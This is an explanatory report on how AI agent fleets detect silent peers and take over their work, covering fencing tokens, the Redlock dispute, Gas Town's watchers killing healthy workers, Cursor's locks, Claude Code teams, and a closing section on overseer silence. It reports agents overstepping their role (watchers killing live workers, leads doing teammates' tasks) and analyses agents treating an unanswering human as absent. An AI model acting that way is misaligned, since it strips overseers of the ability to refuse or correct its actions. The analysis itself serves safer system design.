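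Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, use such numbers, which they call generation numbers, in a system where AI agents can work as a chain. Applied to three agents of the billing fleet, it works like this:

1. A finishes its step, sends the result and the remaining plan to B, and keeps a copy.
2. B does its own step, passes the work on to R, and tells A that it is done.
3. If A's failure detector reports that B has failed before this message arrives, A finds a replacement and sends it the copy with a higher generation number.
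4. If B had already passed the work on, two versions of the task are now moving down the chain. An agent that has received the newer version drops the older one when it arrives.

Nothing in step 4 prevents the older version from staying ahead and finishing first.

In PANDA, as in SWIM, an agent wrongly reported as failed can correct the report, and PANDA allows this even after the others have removed the agent. An agent that hasn't received any messages for a while also asks several others whether they still consider it alive.

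Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested PANDA on questions that require information from two Wikipedia pages, and made at least one agent crash during every task. All three versions of PANDA, including the chain, produced an answer every time, while three competing systems never did. This is strong evidence that PANDA recovers from crashes, but it shows little about wrong takeovers, because the agents really had crashed and looking up a Wikipedia page twice does no harm. A formal check of the design verified several properties, including that every task eventually completes or fails, but it didn't cover whether each step runs only once.

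### One late write, with and without a check

A fencing token is a term number that an agent must include with every request to a shared resource, such as a file store. The resource itself rejects requests with outdated numbers. Kleppmann illustrates this with a client that holds token 33 and pauses too long. In the billing fleet, the resource could be the company's price list, which only one worker at a time may edit.

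1. A gets the lease for the price list, with token 33.
2. A reads the list, which gives $20 as the price of the basic plan, and starts to add a student discount. Then A's program freezes, and its lease lapses.
3. B gets the lease, with token 34.
4. B raises the price of the basic plan to $25 and sends the new list with token 34. The storage server saves it and records 34 as the highest token so far.
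5. A wakes up and continues where it left off. It sends its own version of the list, with the student discount and the old price of $20, and token 33.
6. The server compares 33 with 34 and refuses the write.

Without the check, the first five steps are the same, but the server saves A's list, which overwrites B's change and sets the basic plan back to $20. Nobody gets an error message, and B has already reported that the new price is in effect. The lease service worked correctly in both cases.

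Step 6 doesn't depend on a clock, so it works however long A was frozen. But it does depend on three other things.

The numbers must always rise. If a single machine issues them and staff restore it from yesterday's backup, it may issue the same number twice. If several machines issue them, their separate counters can get out of step. Kleppmann expects that issuing the numbers reliably requires a consensus algorithm, and recommends existing systems such as ZooKeeper that provide rising numbers.

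Fencing also requires the server to have received the newer token. Suppose A wakes up between steps 3 and 4, after B has read the list but before B has written anything. The highest token the server has recorded is 33, so the server accepts A's write, and B then overwrites that write without seeing it. Kleppmann's advice to use tokens for every access solves this problem, because the server would record 34 on B's first read.

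Finally, every resource has to take part in the locking protocol. Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!* makes this a condition for any distributed lock to work. If the billing software keeps a second copy of the prices on a server that doesn't check tokens, A can still overwrite that copy.

When the server refuses A's write, A may try again, as AI agents often do after an error. If it requests a new lease, gets token 35, and sends the same outdated list, the token check won't stop the write because the new token is valid.

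In *HearthNet*, the smart-home system, each lease names the agent, the device, the permitted action, the expiry time and the version of the shared record on which the permission was based. An agent with outdated information has to load the current record before it can get a new lease. In five trials, the system refused every command based on an outdated record, and in five more it refused every expired or invalid lease. It refused no valid commands. Ten trials with four agents is a small test, but the checks are simple comparisons in ordinary code, so the results are more convincing than they would be for a model's judgement. The checks took less than a hundredth of a millisecond in 95% of cases, compared with one to five seconds for a typical model call. However, only the root agent can issue leases, so no device can change while that agent is down.

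*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) applies the same idea to any material that agents share. The server records which version of each item an agent has fetched, and rejects the agent's save if any of those items has changed since. In a stress test of this system and two standard databases, the servers rejected 427,308 of 472,750 attempted saves as conflicts, and no agent silently overwrote another's work. In a small test without such a check, four agents writing to the same item overwrote one another in all 20 trials.

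This method can only check what the server can observe. In Khan's main test, only 26.1% of the items an agent used in a given step appeared as fetches in that step. Counting everything fetched during the session raised the share, but Khan estimates it stayed below 70%. Preventing lost work also doesn't guarantee a coherent result. When several agents wrote in one shared text, contradictions appeared in every result with the check on and in 85.6% with it off, because the check preserved all contributions, including those that clashed.

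### Switching the suspect off

With forced shutdown, resources don't need to check a number. Before A takes over, it has S's process killed or S's machine switched off. This works if the order arrives, stops everything S was doing, and A receives confirmation before taking over. But if S is silent because of a network partition, the same partition may block the order. A then has to leave the role empty or take over without knowing whether S has stopped. GitHub's file servers had this problem in December 2012.

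Killing an agent doesn't necessarily stop the work it has started. In an early version of Metere's system, 15 simulation processes kept running after their supervisors had died. Pausing an agent also left its simulation running, because the launching software had put the simulation in a separate session. The current version finds and freezes all the processes that descend from the agent, looks for any new ones, and only then kills them. When Metere later simulated removing one agent's security device, that agent's simulation was gone within 58 milliseconds, and the other 15 agents continued. But no supervisor can find everything this way. Work that an agent has started on a rented cloud server or submitted to another company continues after the agent's own machine is off.

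If the suspicion was false, a pause does less harm than a shutdown, because the process keeps its memory and can resume.

Metere's system first pauses a silent machine and removes it from the group only after the coordinators have made a set number of further decisions, at about one per second. The count stops if too few coordinators are available to make a decision, so a failure among them can't cause them to remove the whole fleet.

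### The dispute over Redlock

Redis is an in-memory database popular for short-lived data. Its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, also designed Redlock, a method for obtaining a lease from several independent Redis servers, usually five. A client asks all of them for the lease and holds it if a majority agrees in time. In February 2016, Kleppmann argued that Redlock is unsafe for uses where a mistake could corrupt data.

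His first objection was that Redlock provides no fencing tokens. Each lease comes with a random value, which doesn't show whether one lease is newer than another. A client that pauses for too long can therefore do the same damage that A did to the price list.

He also argued that Redlock depends on accurate timing even when no client pauses. Suppose client 1 gets a lease from servers A, B and C. The clock on server C then jumps forward, so the lease expires early there. Client 2 gets a lease from C, D and E, and both clients now have leases from a majority of the five servers. In a well-designed consensus system, bad timing can delay a decision but can't produce two contradictory ones.

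Kleppmann distinguished two reasons for using a lock. The first is to avoid duplicate work. If such a lock fails, a company pays a few cents for extra computing or a customer gets the same notification twice, so a single Redis server is good enough. The second is to prevent errors such as corrupting a file or giving a patient the wrong dose of a drug. For that, he recommended a consensus system with fencing tokens. He considered Redlock too complicated for the first purpose and not safe enough for the second.

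Sanfilippo replied the next day on his blog, antirez (2016). He wrote that Redlock only needs clocks to run at roughly the same speed, not to show the same time, and that it could tolerate even an error of 10%. Clocks jump because administrators change them or time services are badly configured, and both are avoidable. He agreed that Redis should switch to a monotonic clock, which removes most of this problem.

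Sanfilippo also rejected one of Kleppmann's examples, in which a client pauses while the servers' answers are on their way and resumes after its lease has expired. He was right about this example, because a Redlock client checks the time before it requests the lease and again after it receives the answers, and discards the lease if too much time has passed. The remaining danger is a pause after the second check, which affects every lease that expires.

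His best argument was that if a storage server can use tokens to put writes in order and refuse the old ones, there is little reason to use a strong lock. People need locks most for things that can't check a token, such as another company's service or a machine that moves physical objects. Where a server can check, he argued, Redlock's random value is enough. A client writes its value next to the data when it starts work, and the server saves the result only if that value is still there. In the price-list example, B would replace A's value with its own, and the server would refuse A's late write.

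This protects the price list from lost updates, but in a takeover the order in which the agents got their leases still matters. Suppose A freezes just before writing its random value. B takes over, writes its own value and starts editing. Then A resumes and replaces B's value. The server now refuses B's work and accepts A's, although A's lease has expired and B has replaced A. With numbered tokens, the server would have refused A's work.

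Both proposals require the resource to check incoming writes. If it can't, neither a consensus system nor Redlock will stop a write that arrives after the lease has expired. Sanfilippo's question about outside services therefore remains open. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a guide on his website, now recommends consensus systems or proper fencing where a violation would be catastrophic.

### Halting or carrying on

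During a partition, a fleet can stop until it is sure who is in charge, or let both sides continue and sort out the differences later.

Vitess, a system that spreads a MySQL database over many servers, tends to halt when continuing could put data at risk. Bhayani (2026), an engineer, explains that its primary waits for at least one replica to confirm each write. A primary that has lost all its replicas therefore stalls instead of building up a separate history. Another program, VTOrc, replaces failed primaries automatically, but according to the Vitess documentation, it always follows the operator's rules for protecting data. If it can't confirm that promoting a replica will lose nothing, it leaves the decision to a person, and some queries fail or wait until then. Bhayani argues for this approach because a stalled database can recover, while two conflicting histories may be impossible to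 reconcile.

People can still force a change of primary. Vitess has an emergency command that treats the old primary as dead, doesn't try to get data from it, and promotes a replica only once that replica is the most up to date of those available.

NVIDIA designed AIStore, its storage system for AI applications, so that when a network failure splits a cluster, each part elects its own leader and keeps serving users. The developers considered making the cluster read-only, shutting down suspect nodes, and letting outside servers settle elections. They concluded that each option would require complicated code that must decide correctly in very little time. Such code can fail, and it can mistake a harmless network delay for a split. In one of their own production systems, a wrong network setting had caused a flood of missed heartbeats and eventually a split.

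Since version 3.26, AIStore has had a command that merges two clusters after a split. The procedure takes about ten steps, three of which the software can undo. To test the command, the developers built a tool that splits healthy clusters.

This approach suits AIStore better than it would suit a billing database. Many AIStore clusters hold copies of files from another storage service, so they can fetch the latest versions again after a merge. A billing database has no such original to restore from if two orchestrators have each charged customers for a month.

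An AI agent fleet can decide this separately for each kind of action. Metere's system always allows reversible actions but requires a valid lease for irreversible ones. In the billing fleet, workers on both sides of a partition could keep writing code in separate copies, while nobody merges changes, deletes records or sends invoices. Deciding which actions are reversible is difficult. In Metere's system, the program requesting permission also labels the action, so it will get permission for a deletion if it labels the deletion reversible.

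### Services that check no token

An email provider has no record of which of a company's agents is currently in charge of invoices, so if two agents have the password, it will send emails for both. Most payment services and other outside systems work the same way.

If a device or service can't check a lease, a fleet can put a program in front of it that does. HearthNet does this for household devices such as light bulbs, using a small program called an adapter that checks the lease and passes on only valid commands. A billing fleet could give its email password only to an adapter, which would reject any request with an outdated token. But the agents must have no other way to send email, and the adapter can't recall a message sent just before the takeover. In Metere's test, a request that one agent had sent to its model shortly before the pause still completed.

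The adapter may also be unable to tell whether an action has happened, just as an online shop can't tell whether a payment went through if it gets no response. Many services therefore accept an idempotency key, a label that identifies a request. If the adapter repeats the request with the same key, the service recognises it and doesn't carry out the action twice.

Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose that outside services do more to support agents. A service could treat each action as tentative until the orchestrator confirms it, and cancel it if no confirmation arrives. A payment, for example, would begin as a reservation. The service could also accept a condition, such as "pay this only if the supplier's account details haven't changed". If an action has to take effect at once, the service should specify in advance how to reverse it, for instance with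 a refund. This is a proposal for the future. Some actions also have no real reversal, such as an email the customer has already read, for which the agent can only send an apology.

### Running a task again gives different actions

When an ordinary program crashes, its replacement can often run the same steps again with the same result. Mraz and colleagues point out that this doesn't work with AI agents, because a model's output is partly random. A second run may send different messages, edit different files or call different services. It may also repeat actions that have already taken effect.

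Idempotency keys only partly solve this. Suppose A is reminding customers about overdue bills. It emails customer X and then goes silent, and B restarts the task. If the key depends on the wording of the email, B's slightly different reminder gets a new key, and X receives two reminders. If the key depends only on the step, such as "first email of task 17", and B starts with customer Y, the service treats that email as a repeat and drops it, so Y gets no reminder. A key such as "reminder to X for bill 512" works, but only if someone has worked out in advance what counts as the same action, which may not be possible for an open-ended task.

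Mraz and colleagues suggest recording every model output and every tool response. B would then follow A's record to its end without calling the model again, and make new decisions only from there. The record must survive A's crash, so A can't keep it only on its own machine. A might also send an email and crash before recording it, so the fleet still needs keys for the last few actions.

If A is still running, it may add to its record while B reads it. Both agents then continue from the last entry and make different choices from then on.

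The agents' knowledge is even harder to restore. According to Mraz and colleagues, a fleet can restore files from a saved copy and keep a complete log of the orchestrator's task list, but an agent's context is the result of earlier model outputs. If A spends an hour comparing ways to fix a bug and goes silent before writing anything down, B has to start the comparison again and may reach a different conclusion. If A left half-finished changes, B has to infer from them what A was trying to do.

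Mraz and colleagues see one advantage of AI agents over ordinary programs: an agent can inspect a half-finished change and try to complete or repair it, whereas a database can usually only undo it. To do this safely, B would need a full list of what A had read and changed. Mraz and colleagues found no existing orchestrator that tracks conflicts across agents' own files, the orchestrator's records and outside services.

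## What AI agent fleets have done when a peer went quiet

AI agent fleets are much newer than databases, and there are fewer detailed accounts of their failures. The best record comes from Gas Town, an open-source system for running many coding agents at once. Its watchers repeatedly killed agents that were still working. At the software company Cursor, agents waited for locks that other agents had failed to release. In Anthropic's Claude Code, lead agents sometimes do their teammates' tasks instead of letting the teammates finish.

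### Gas Town's chain of watchers

At the start of January 2026, the programmer Steve Yegge launched Gas Town, which runs each agent in its own terminal session on the user's computer. An orchestrator called the Mayor assigns tasks. Short-lived workers carry them out and submit the results to the Refinery, an agent that merges finished changes. Longer-lived workers, called the "crew", do work that needs discussion with the user, such as designs and reviews.

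Several other parts of the system exist only to watch these agents. Gas Town's *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain* describes how they fit together:

1. The **daemon** is an ordinary program. Every three minutes, it checks which sessions exist and starts Boot.
2. **Boot** is an AI agent with a single job. It examines the Deacon, decides whether to wake it, and exits.
3. The **Deacon** is an AI agent that runs continuously and patrols the whole installation.
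4. A **Witness**, one per project, is an AI agent that watches that project's short-lived workers.

The Deacon writes the time to a file at the start of each patrol as its heartbeat. Boot's response depends on how old the latest heartbeat is.

| Age of the heartbeat | Label | What Boot does |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | Fresh | Nothing |
| 5 to 15 minutes | Stale | Sends the Deacon a reminder if it has unread messages |
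| Over 15 minutes | Very stale | Sends the Deacon a message to wake it |

If the Deacon's session has ended, the daemon starts a new one. If the session exists but the Deacon hangs just after a heartbeat, about 18 minutes can pass before Boot tries to wake it. A healthy Deacon on a long patrol can also look very stale, but the only result of Boot's false suspicion is an unnecessary message.

Gas Town uses an AI agent for this check because the daemon can tell only that a session exists, not whether the agent in it is stuck. In the developers' example, an agent writing a large file and an agent hung at a tool's prompt may both have gone 15 minutes without sending a heartbeat, but Boot can read the terminal and look for the difference. The developers rejected two simpler designs. A Deacon watching itself could not detect that it had hung, and an ordinary program could not interpret the text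 on a terminal.

When the terminal software is unavailable, an ordinary program replaces the AI version of Boot and restarts the Deacon whenever its heartbeat is stale. This is a weakness in the design because Boot responds most drastically when it has the least evidence.

The chain can also miss real failures. The daemon checked only whether a session existed, so a session whose AI program had died still counted as running and blocked a replacement.

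### How the Deacon killed live workers

The Deacon was less careful with the workers than Boot was with the Deacon. Soon after the launch, workers began dying in the middle of their tasks, and for nearly a week nobody knew why. In *Gas Town Emergency User Manual*, a post of 13 January 2026, Yegge identified the Deacon as the cause. It had been cleaning up workers it took for stale and "murdering entire crews mid-task".

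This was false suspicion followed by a forced shutdown, which destroyed work in progress. It was probably not split-brain, because Yegge doesn't mention a second agent doing a victim's task while the victim was still running.

Gas Town's *Changelog* (2026) records the first fix in version 0.2.3, released on 9 January, which removed the Deacon's power to kill sessions. The Deacon could then only search for dead sessions, report what it found, and file a request, called a death warrant, for Boot to handle. According to the changelog, this protects a worker's context, its progress on the current task and anything it hasn't saved. Code already saved was safer, because Gas Town normally keeps a worker's files when its session ends.

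The developers believed the fix was correct but had not tested it much, and they advised users to start with the Deacon paused. Four days later, Yegge was still limiting how many batches of tasks he ran at once "until I know the murder spree is over".

Neither Yegge nor the changelog gives the number of workers killed or the rule by which the Deacon judged them stale. Gas Town's *Polecat Lifecycle* offers a possible clue. ("Polecat" is Gas Town's name for a short-lived worker.) It allows a worker only three states:

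- A *working* agent is doing its task.
- A *stalled* agent stopped before finishing.
- A *zombie* finished its task but failed to shut down.

According to this page, any worker that isn't working is a sign that something has broken. A watcher that follows these definitions has no way to classify a quiet worker as healthy, which may have encouraged the killings.

The Deacon was itself an AI agent, so the incident casts some doubt on the theory that AI judgement solves the problem. A later design document blames mechanical rules, which can't distinguish an agent that is thinking deeply from one that is hung. Such rules could be at fault even though the Deacon was an AI agent. The first fix made it run its search in report-only mode, which suggests that it had previously used a ready-made command that found supposedly dead sessions and killed them. If so, the Deacon ran the command, but a fixed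 rule probably determined which sessions were killed.

### Asking the suspect before killing it

Gas Town's developers then designed a procedure that gives a suspect the chance to prove that it is alive. Gas Town's *Dog Infrastructure* describes the steps, which a simple program carries out without an AI model:

1. An agent files a death warrant that names the suspect and gives the reason.
2. The program types a message into the suspect's terminal, asking it to answer "ALIVE" within 60 seconds.
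3. If the answer appears, the program cancels the warrant. If not, it asks again and waits 120 seconds, then asks a third time and waits 240 seconds.
4. If the suspect hasn't answered after these seven minutes, the program kills its session.

By default, the program can handle five warrants at once, and the rest have to wait. The procedure resembles SWIM's, in which a suspected computer can send out a denial. But a computer can usually respond in a fraction of a second, whereas an AI agent may have to finish what it is doing first.

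Seven minutes may not be long enough for that. In the earlier illustration with Pareto-distributed turn lengths, an agent that has been busy for 30 minutes has a 73% chance of staying busy for at least seven more. If it reads messages only at the end of its turn, the program would kill it in those cases even though it is healthy. The program would be much less likely to kill an agent that reads messages between the steps of a turn, unless a single step takes seven minutes or more.

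The test could also pass an agent that has failed. The program looks for the word "ALIVE" in the suspect agent's terminal, but its own question contains that word and appears in the same terminal. Unless the program ignores its own message, it will treat dead agents as alive. An agent that keeps repeating a failed step might also answer correctly, so the test can't rule out a gray failure.

### Other watchers that killed healthy agents

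Other parts of Gas Town could also kill or remove agents, each by its own rule, so removing the Deacon's power to kill was not enough. The changelog lists several more cases.

| Version | What did the killing | Which agents were at risk | What the developers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.0, 1 March | The Witness | Idle workers | The Witness now leaves them alone |
| 0.11.0, 5 March | A detector for hung sessions | Healthy Witnesses and Refineries | They removed the detector and moved the job to a plugin |
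| 0.13.0, 29 March | A plugin for cleaning up sessions | Crew members | They removed the plugin |
| 0.13.0, 29 March | A clean-up of orphaned processes | Agents of other Gas Town installations | The clean-up now spares them |

The first case followed a change in what workers did after finishing a task. In January, they were supposed to vanish, and Yegge called "idle polecats" a false belief that agents kept writing back into the code and documentation. Version 0.9.0 introduced workers that stay available for later tasks, so idleness became healthy and the Witness had to stop removing workers for it.

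A long timeout may not have been enough to protect healthy agents from the hung-session detector. Gas Town's *Polecat Lifecycle and Patrol Coordination* (2026), a design document from February, sets the limit at 30 minutes without terminal output and describes such limits as intentionally generous. If the detector still used that limit in March, it was killing healthy agents despite it. One plausible reason is that a Refinery with nothing to merge prints nothing, so it stays silent while its queue is empty, which can last longer than any fixed timeout.

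Losing these agents also mattered more than losing an ordinary worker. When the detector killed a Witness, that project's workers went without their closest monitor until the daemon started a new one.

In March, the daemon also killed workers because of an outdated record. Gas Town stored assignments in both the worker's record and the task's record, but the program that handed out tasks had stopped updating the worker's record. When a worker received a new task, its record could still point to an old, finished one. The daemon read that record, treated the worker as having no work, and killed it after 15 minutes. *fix* (dannomayernotabot, 2026) made the daemon check the tasks' records before killing a worker. In a test, 13 reused workers were given new tasks, and the daemon killed none of them in 20 minutes, compared with at least four before the change.

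This was not, strictly speaking, false suspicion, because the daemon never classified the workers as crashed. Its log labelled them "working-no-hook", meaning they were working but had no task attached. A better heartbeat would not have helped, because the daemon already had correct evidence that the workers were alive but was using the wrong evidence to judge whether anyone needed them.

The test also can't give a rate, because it was a single run and dannomayernotabot doesn't report how many workers were running, or for how long, when the earlier kills occurred.

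Gas Town may be an extreme case. In the 12 days after launch, Yegge merged about 44,000 lines of contributed code that he said no human had looked at. A more cautious team would probably have caught some of these bugs in review. The general problem is that several watchers had separate rules for when an agent counts as dead or unneeded, and correcting one rule left the others unchanged.

### Finishing the work or avoiding duplicates

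The February design document concludes from the Deacon incident that false alarms are worse than slow detection. It treats each worker as the authority on its own state. Others should step in only when the worker can't report that state, for example because its session has died. The Witness, an AI agent, decides whether a worker is stuck.

The document also describes how the Witness should guard against outdated evidence by recording when it found a suspect and checking the suspect again before doing anything destructive. This would save a worker that resumed between the two checks, though one could still resume just after the second. According to an implementation review in March, the Witness now first restarts a suspect's session and no longer automatically deletes its files.

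A restart is a kind of takeover in which a new session replaces the old one. The new session uses the same copy of the code, reads which steps are complete, and continues with the next one. If the old session crashed partway through a step, the new session repeats the whole step.

If the old session is still running, two sessions may do the same step. Gas Town accepts this risk because its developers considered finishing work more important than avoiding duplicate work. They rely on Git, the software that tracks changes to the code, to reject one of the two versions when both sessions try to submit to the same branch (a separate line of changes).

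That protection has a gap if two different workers get the same task. Gas Town gives each worker's branch a unique name, so Git would probably accept both versions, and the duplication would show up only when the Refinery tried to merge them. Git also can't undo anything outside the code. This is a reasonable trade-off for a coding fleet, where most duplicated work costs only money, but the billing fleet could end up sending every invoice twice.

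Restarting agents freely is also risky, because if a task makes every worker crash, each replacement will crash too. By design, the Witness should stop restarting workers after three crashes on the same step and report the problem to the Mayor. Gas Town still had a "spawn storm" (the changelog's term), and version 0.12.0 limited the number of restarts and the total number of active workers. Version 0.13.0 fixed a bug that could start a second Mayor at startup. Two Mayors would have been a split-brain in the orchestrator's role, although the changelog records no damage from one.

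Version 0.13.0 also added a helper that regularly saves workers' unfinished changes. This doesn't make wrong kills less likely, but a killed worker loses only its unwritten reasoning and the changes made since the last save.

### What became of the project

Within months, Yegge moved on from Gas Town to a successor, Gas City, which he announced in April 2026 in *Welcome to Gas City*. Gas City is a rewrite that lets users arrange their agents in any structure, instead of Gas Town's fixed set of roles. By May, according to a note on his website, Yegge had moved all his own work to it. Other people kept maintaining Gas Town, and *gastownhall/gastown v1.2.1* came out by June.

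Gas Town apparently ended for reasons other than the killings. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Yegge as saying in August that it had worked brilliantly until Anthropic released its model Opus 4.7. According to Yegge, the new model always had a few more changes to make to Gas Town itself and never got to the real work. He mentions other problems without naming them, and says he had only used Gas Town to build Gas Town. The project is therefore a good record of how watchers can fail, but it gives little evidence of how often they fail in a mature fleet with outside customers.

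### Locks that nobody released at Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had the opposite problem in its experiments with large fleets. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes a first design in which all agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent read what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

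Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, and some tried to obtain a lock they already had. Others changed the file without obtaining the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

If the lock was the only thing slowing them down, that output implies each agent held it for a third to a half of its working time. Claiming a task in a shared file should take a few seconds, so even without any crashes, the agents were probably holding the lock while they did other things.

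These were abandoned claims. An agent reserved something and then crashed, forgot about it or moved on. The other agents erred by waiting too long, not by wrongly taking over work. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that a lock expired or that another agent could break it. A lease would have freed the lock after a crash, but the file would then also have needed fencing against late writes.

Cursor replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent can read the file at any time, but a write fails if the file has changed since that agent last read it. If agents A and B both read that task 12 is free and A claims it first, B's claim fails and B has to read the file again. No agent holds a lock, so a crashed agent can't block the others, and the fleet doesn't need to detect the crash to keep the file usable.

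Optimistic concurrency control protects the task list but doesn't show whether an agent will ever finish a task it has claimed. If A claims task 12 and then crashes, the file still lists the task as A's, and somebody has to decide when to give it to another agent.

Lin reports that the new method was simpler and more robust, but that a different problem remained. With nobody in charge, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went round in circles for long periods. Cursor then divided the work among three roles:

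- **Planners** explore the code and create tasks. They can start further planners for particular areas.
- **Workers** each complete an assigned task without coordinating with other workers.
- A **judge** decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The next cycle then starts fresh.

Hundreds of workers could now submit changes to the same branch with few conflicts. In one experiment, agents ran for almost a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Cursor also tried adding an agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it held up more work than it helped.

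The fresh start may also limit how long abandoned claims last. If the planners reassign all tasks in each cycle, a dead worker's claim can last only until the cycle ends. Lin presents the restarts as a remedy for agents that drift off course and doesn't say how the system handles workers that crash. He does report that agents occasionally run for far too long, so it was still unclear when to give up on one.

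Lin's account comes from a company describing its own product research, and the only figure it gives for the coordination failures is the drop from twenty agents to two or three. The list of failures is still credible because it describes a design that Cursor abandoned.

### Task handling in Claude Code's agent teams

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams in which a lead agent coordinates its teammates using a shared task list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed. The lead can assign a task, or a teammate that has finished its work can claim the next one. A file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task at once.

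The lock determines which teammate gets a task, but not what happens if that teammate stops. None of the three task states means "the owner has gone". Teammates also sometimes finish a task without marking it as completed, and no one can claim any tasks that depend on it until its status changes. A task that stays "in progress" may therefore belong to a teammate that is still working, has crashed, or has already finished. If it has finished, redoing the task would be a waste. The lead could learn more by looking for the finished files than by waiting for the status to change.

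The lead is also known to sometimes start doing tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates. A better failure detector would not prevent this, because the lead isn't mistaken about whether a teammate is alive. Two agents can still end up doing the same job or editing the same file, as they can after a false suspicion of failure. The direct remedy is to instruct the lead to wait, or to have the software block it from working on a task that another agent has claimed.

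The system gives the lead and the user only limited evidence about a quiet teammate. Claude Code reports a message as sent once it has written it to the recipient's mailbox file, whether or not the recipient has read it. Idle teammates disappear from the user's on-screen list 30 seconds after the last agent finishes working, so a user could easily conclude that they are gone, although they are still running and can receive messages.

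The lead sends a shutdown request to end a teammate's session, and the teammate can refuse and explain why. This protects a live agent in the middle of a task much better than Gas Town's early clean-ups did. If a teammate hangs and can't answer, the user can select it and stop it directly.

Claude Code doesn't allow a teammate to take over the lead's role. The session that starts the team remains its lead, and nobody can transfer the role. So a teammate that hears nothing from the lead can't appoint itself and leave the team with two leads. But if the lead fails, the team has no orchestrator. The task list stays on the computer, and a user who resumes the session gets the tasks back. A fixed lead is a sensible choice for a small team with a person at the keyboard, but less so for a fleet that has to run unattended through the weekend.

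### Nobody has measured how often agents take over wrongly

Researchers could measure the rate of false takeovers by delaying a live agent's messages for different lengths of time and counting how often its peers chose to replace it. Some runs would need real crashes, because otherwise a team that never replaced anyone would get a perfect score. No published experiment appears to have done this with AI agents.

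The existing experiments don't test whether agents take over from a healthy peer that has gone quiet. In Laws and Nita-Rotaru's tests, the agents really had crashed. *MeshHeal* measures how often its system isolated healthy agents, but the system detected failures from the quality of agents' work rather than from their silence. In Metere's tests, agents without a lease paused, and no other agent took their place.

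Mieczkowski and colleagues came closer to the conditions in which wrong takeovers occur, since their live agents overwrote each other's files. But they didn't silence any agent on purpose, and the agents overwrote files because they coordinated poorly, not because they believed a teammate had failed.

Anyone who runs a fleet could do a basic version of the missing experiment in an afternoon. In the billing fleet, the engineer H could hold back all of S's messages for 5, 15 and 45 minutes in separate trials, using copies of the real data, and record what A and B do. The result would depend heavily on the agents' model, instructions and permissions, so a rate measured in one fleet would be a poor guide to another, and H would have to repeat the trials after each change of model.

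## When the silent party is the overseer

When S, the billing fleet's orchestrator, goes silent, another agent can take its place. Replacing H, the human engineer, is different because H's job is to correct the agents. Suppose B has copied the customer records to a new format and asks H whether it may delete the old ones. After 15 minutes, H has not answered.

Oversight loss occurs when agents keep acting while nobody entitled to correct them can do so. If H dies and the agents stop, work stalls but there is no oversight loss. If H is at lunch and out of reach while the agents carry on, the loss lasts until H returns. It can happen even with H at the keyboard, for example if H keeps sending orders to S after the workers have started taking orders from A.

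### Five reasons for an overseer's silence

| H is | What is happening | Can H still stop B? | If B deletes the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead or gone for good | H has died, or has left the company without a successor | No | Nobody is there to object |
| Absent | H is asleep or at lunch | Only after coming back | H finds out too late |
| Slow | H is checking the backups before answering | Yes | H's answer comes too late |
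| Cut off | H has answered "no", but the network has not delivered it | Only by another route | B acts against H's answer |
| Silent by choice | H has read the question and wants the records kept for now | Yes | B overrides H's decision |

B can't tell from the silence alone which of these cases applies, for the same reasons that A couldn't tell whether S had crashed. Watching for activity on H's computer would help only a little, because it could show that H is present but not whether H has seen the question or is still thinking about it.

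### Why this differs from losing a peer

A human overseer can give an instruction by staying silent, whereas an orchestrator gives instructions only by sending messages. If the overseer has told the agents to delete nothing without approval, the overseer can refuse a deletion by doing nothing. An agent that treats this silence as a failure takes away the overseer's easiest way to refuse.

The requests that H leaves unanswered are probably not typical, so the usual approval rate is a poor guide to what H would have answered. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 93% of permission prompts. Suppose H gets 100 requests, approves 93 and refuses seven. H approves most of the harmless ones at a glance, so only 10% of the approvals take longer than a minute. The refusals take more thought, and five of the seven take longer than a minute.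 Of the roughly 14 requests still open after a minute, H will refuse five, or about 35%. The figures for H's speed are made up, but the approval rate becomes a worse guide whenever people take longer over the requests they end up refusing.

B also has a stake in the answer. Whereas A gets extra work when it wrongly decides that S has crashed, B escapes a restriction when it decides that H is absent. This matters even if B doesn't want power. If developers trained B to finish tasks, and it needs an answer to a question before it can finish one, concluding that nobody is there to answer lets it finish. So an agent shouldn't be the only judge of whether its overseer is absent, even if it judges its peers well.

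### Sixty seconds in Claude Code

Claude Code has a tool called AskUserQuestion, which the model uses to stop mid-task and offer the user a choice of answers. Anthropic says in its developer guide that the tool pauses the work until an answer comes back.

Claude Code version 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026, gave users 60 seconds to answer, as the programmer Olaf Alders recounts in *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature* (2026). If no answer came in time, the tool told the model that the user might be away from the keyboard and that it should proceed using its best judgement. In one of Alders's own sessions, the model then wrote, "The user stepped away," stating as fact what the tool had raised only as a possibility.

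nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, an opinion piece based on Alders's analysis, gives more details. The countdown appeared on screen only for the last 20 seconds. If a user had answered part of a set of questions, the tool submitted those answers and the model guessed the rest.

The headline of that piece is overstated, since the timer didn't apply to permission prompts or plan approvals. A user who required permission for every command still had to give it. But some users turn off permission prompts or approve whole classes of commands in advance, and a question from the model could be their last chance to intervene.

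The timer treated some users as absent when they were at their desks. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes a programmer who was still considering the options when Claude Code chose one and started work. This happened three times before the programmer looked for the cause.

Aleksey Nogin, a user, filed an issue report early on 2 July UTC, within hours of the release. The report drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. Less than an hour after Nogin filed it, another user posted an undocumented variable that changed the time limit. The release notes for that version and the next did not mention the timer.

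Version 2.1.200 followed on 3 July. According to Anthropic's release note, Claude Code no longer continues past an unanswered question by default, but users can turn on a time limit. Thariq, the Claude Code engineer who had made the original change, apologised publicly and wrote that it should have been opt-in and in the release notes from the start.

Alders left most of the research to Claude and advised readers to check anything they wanted to rely on. The release note and Thariq's apology confirm the main points.

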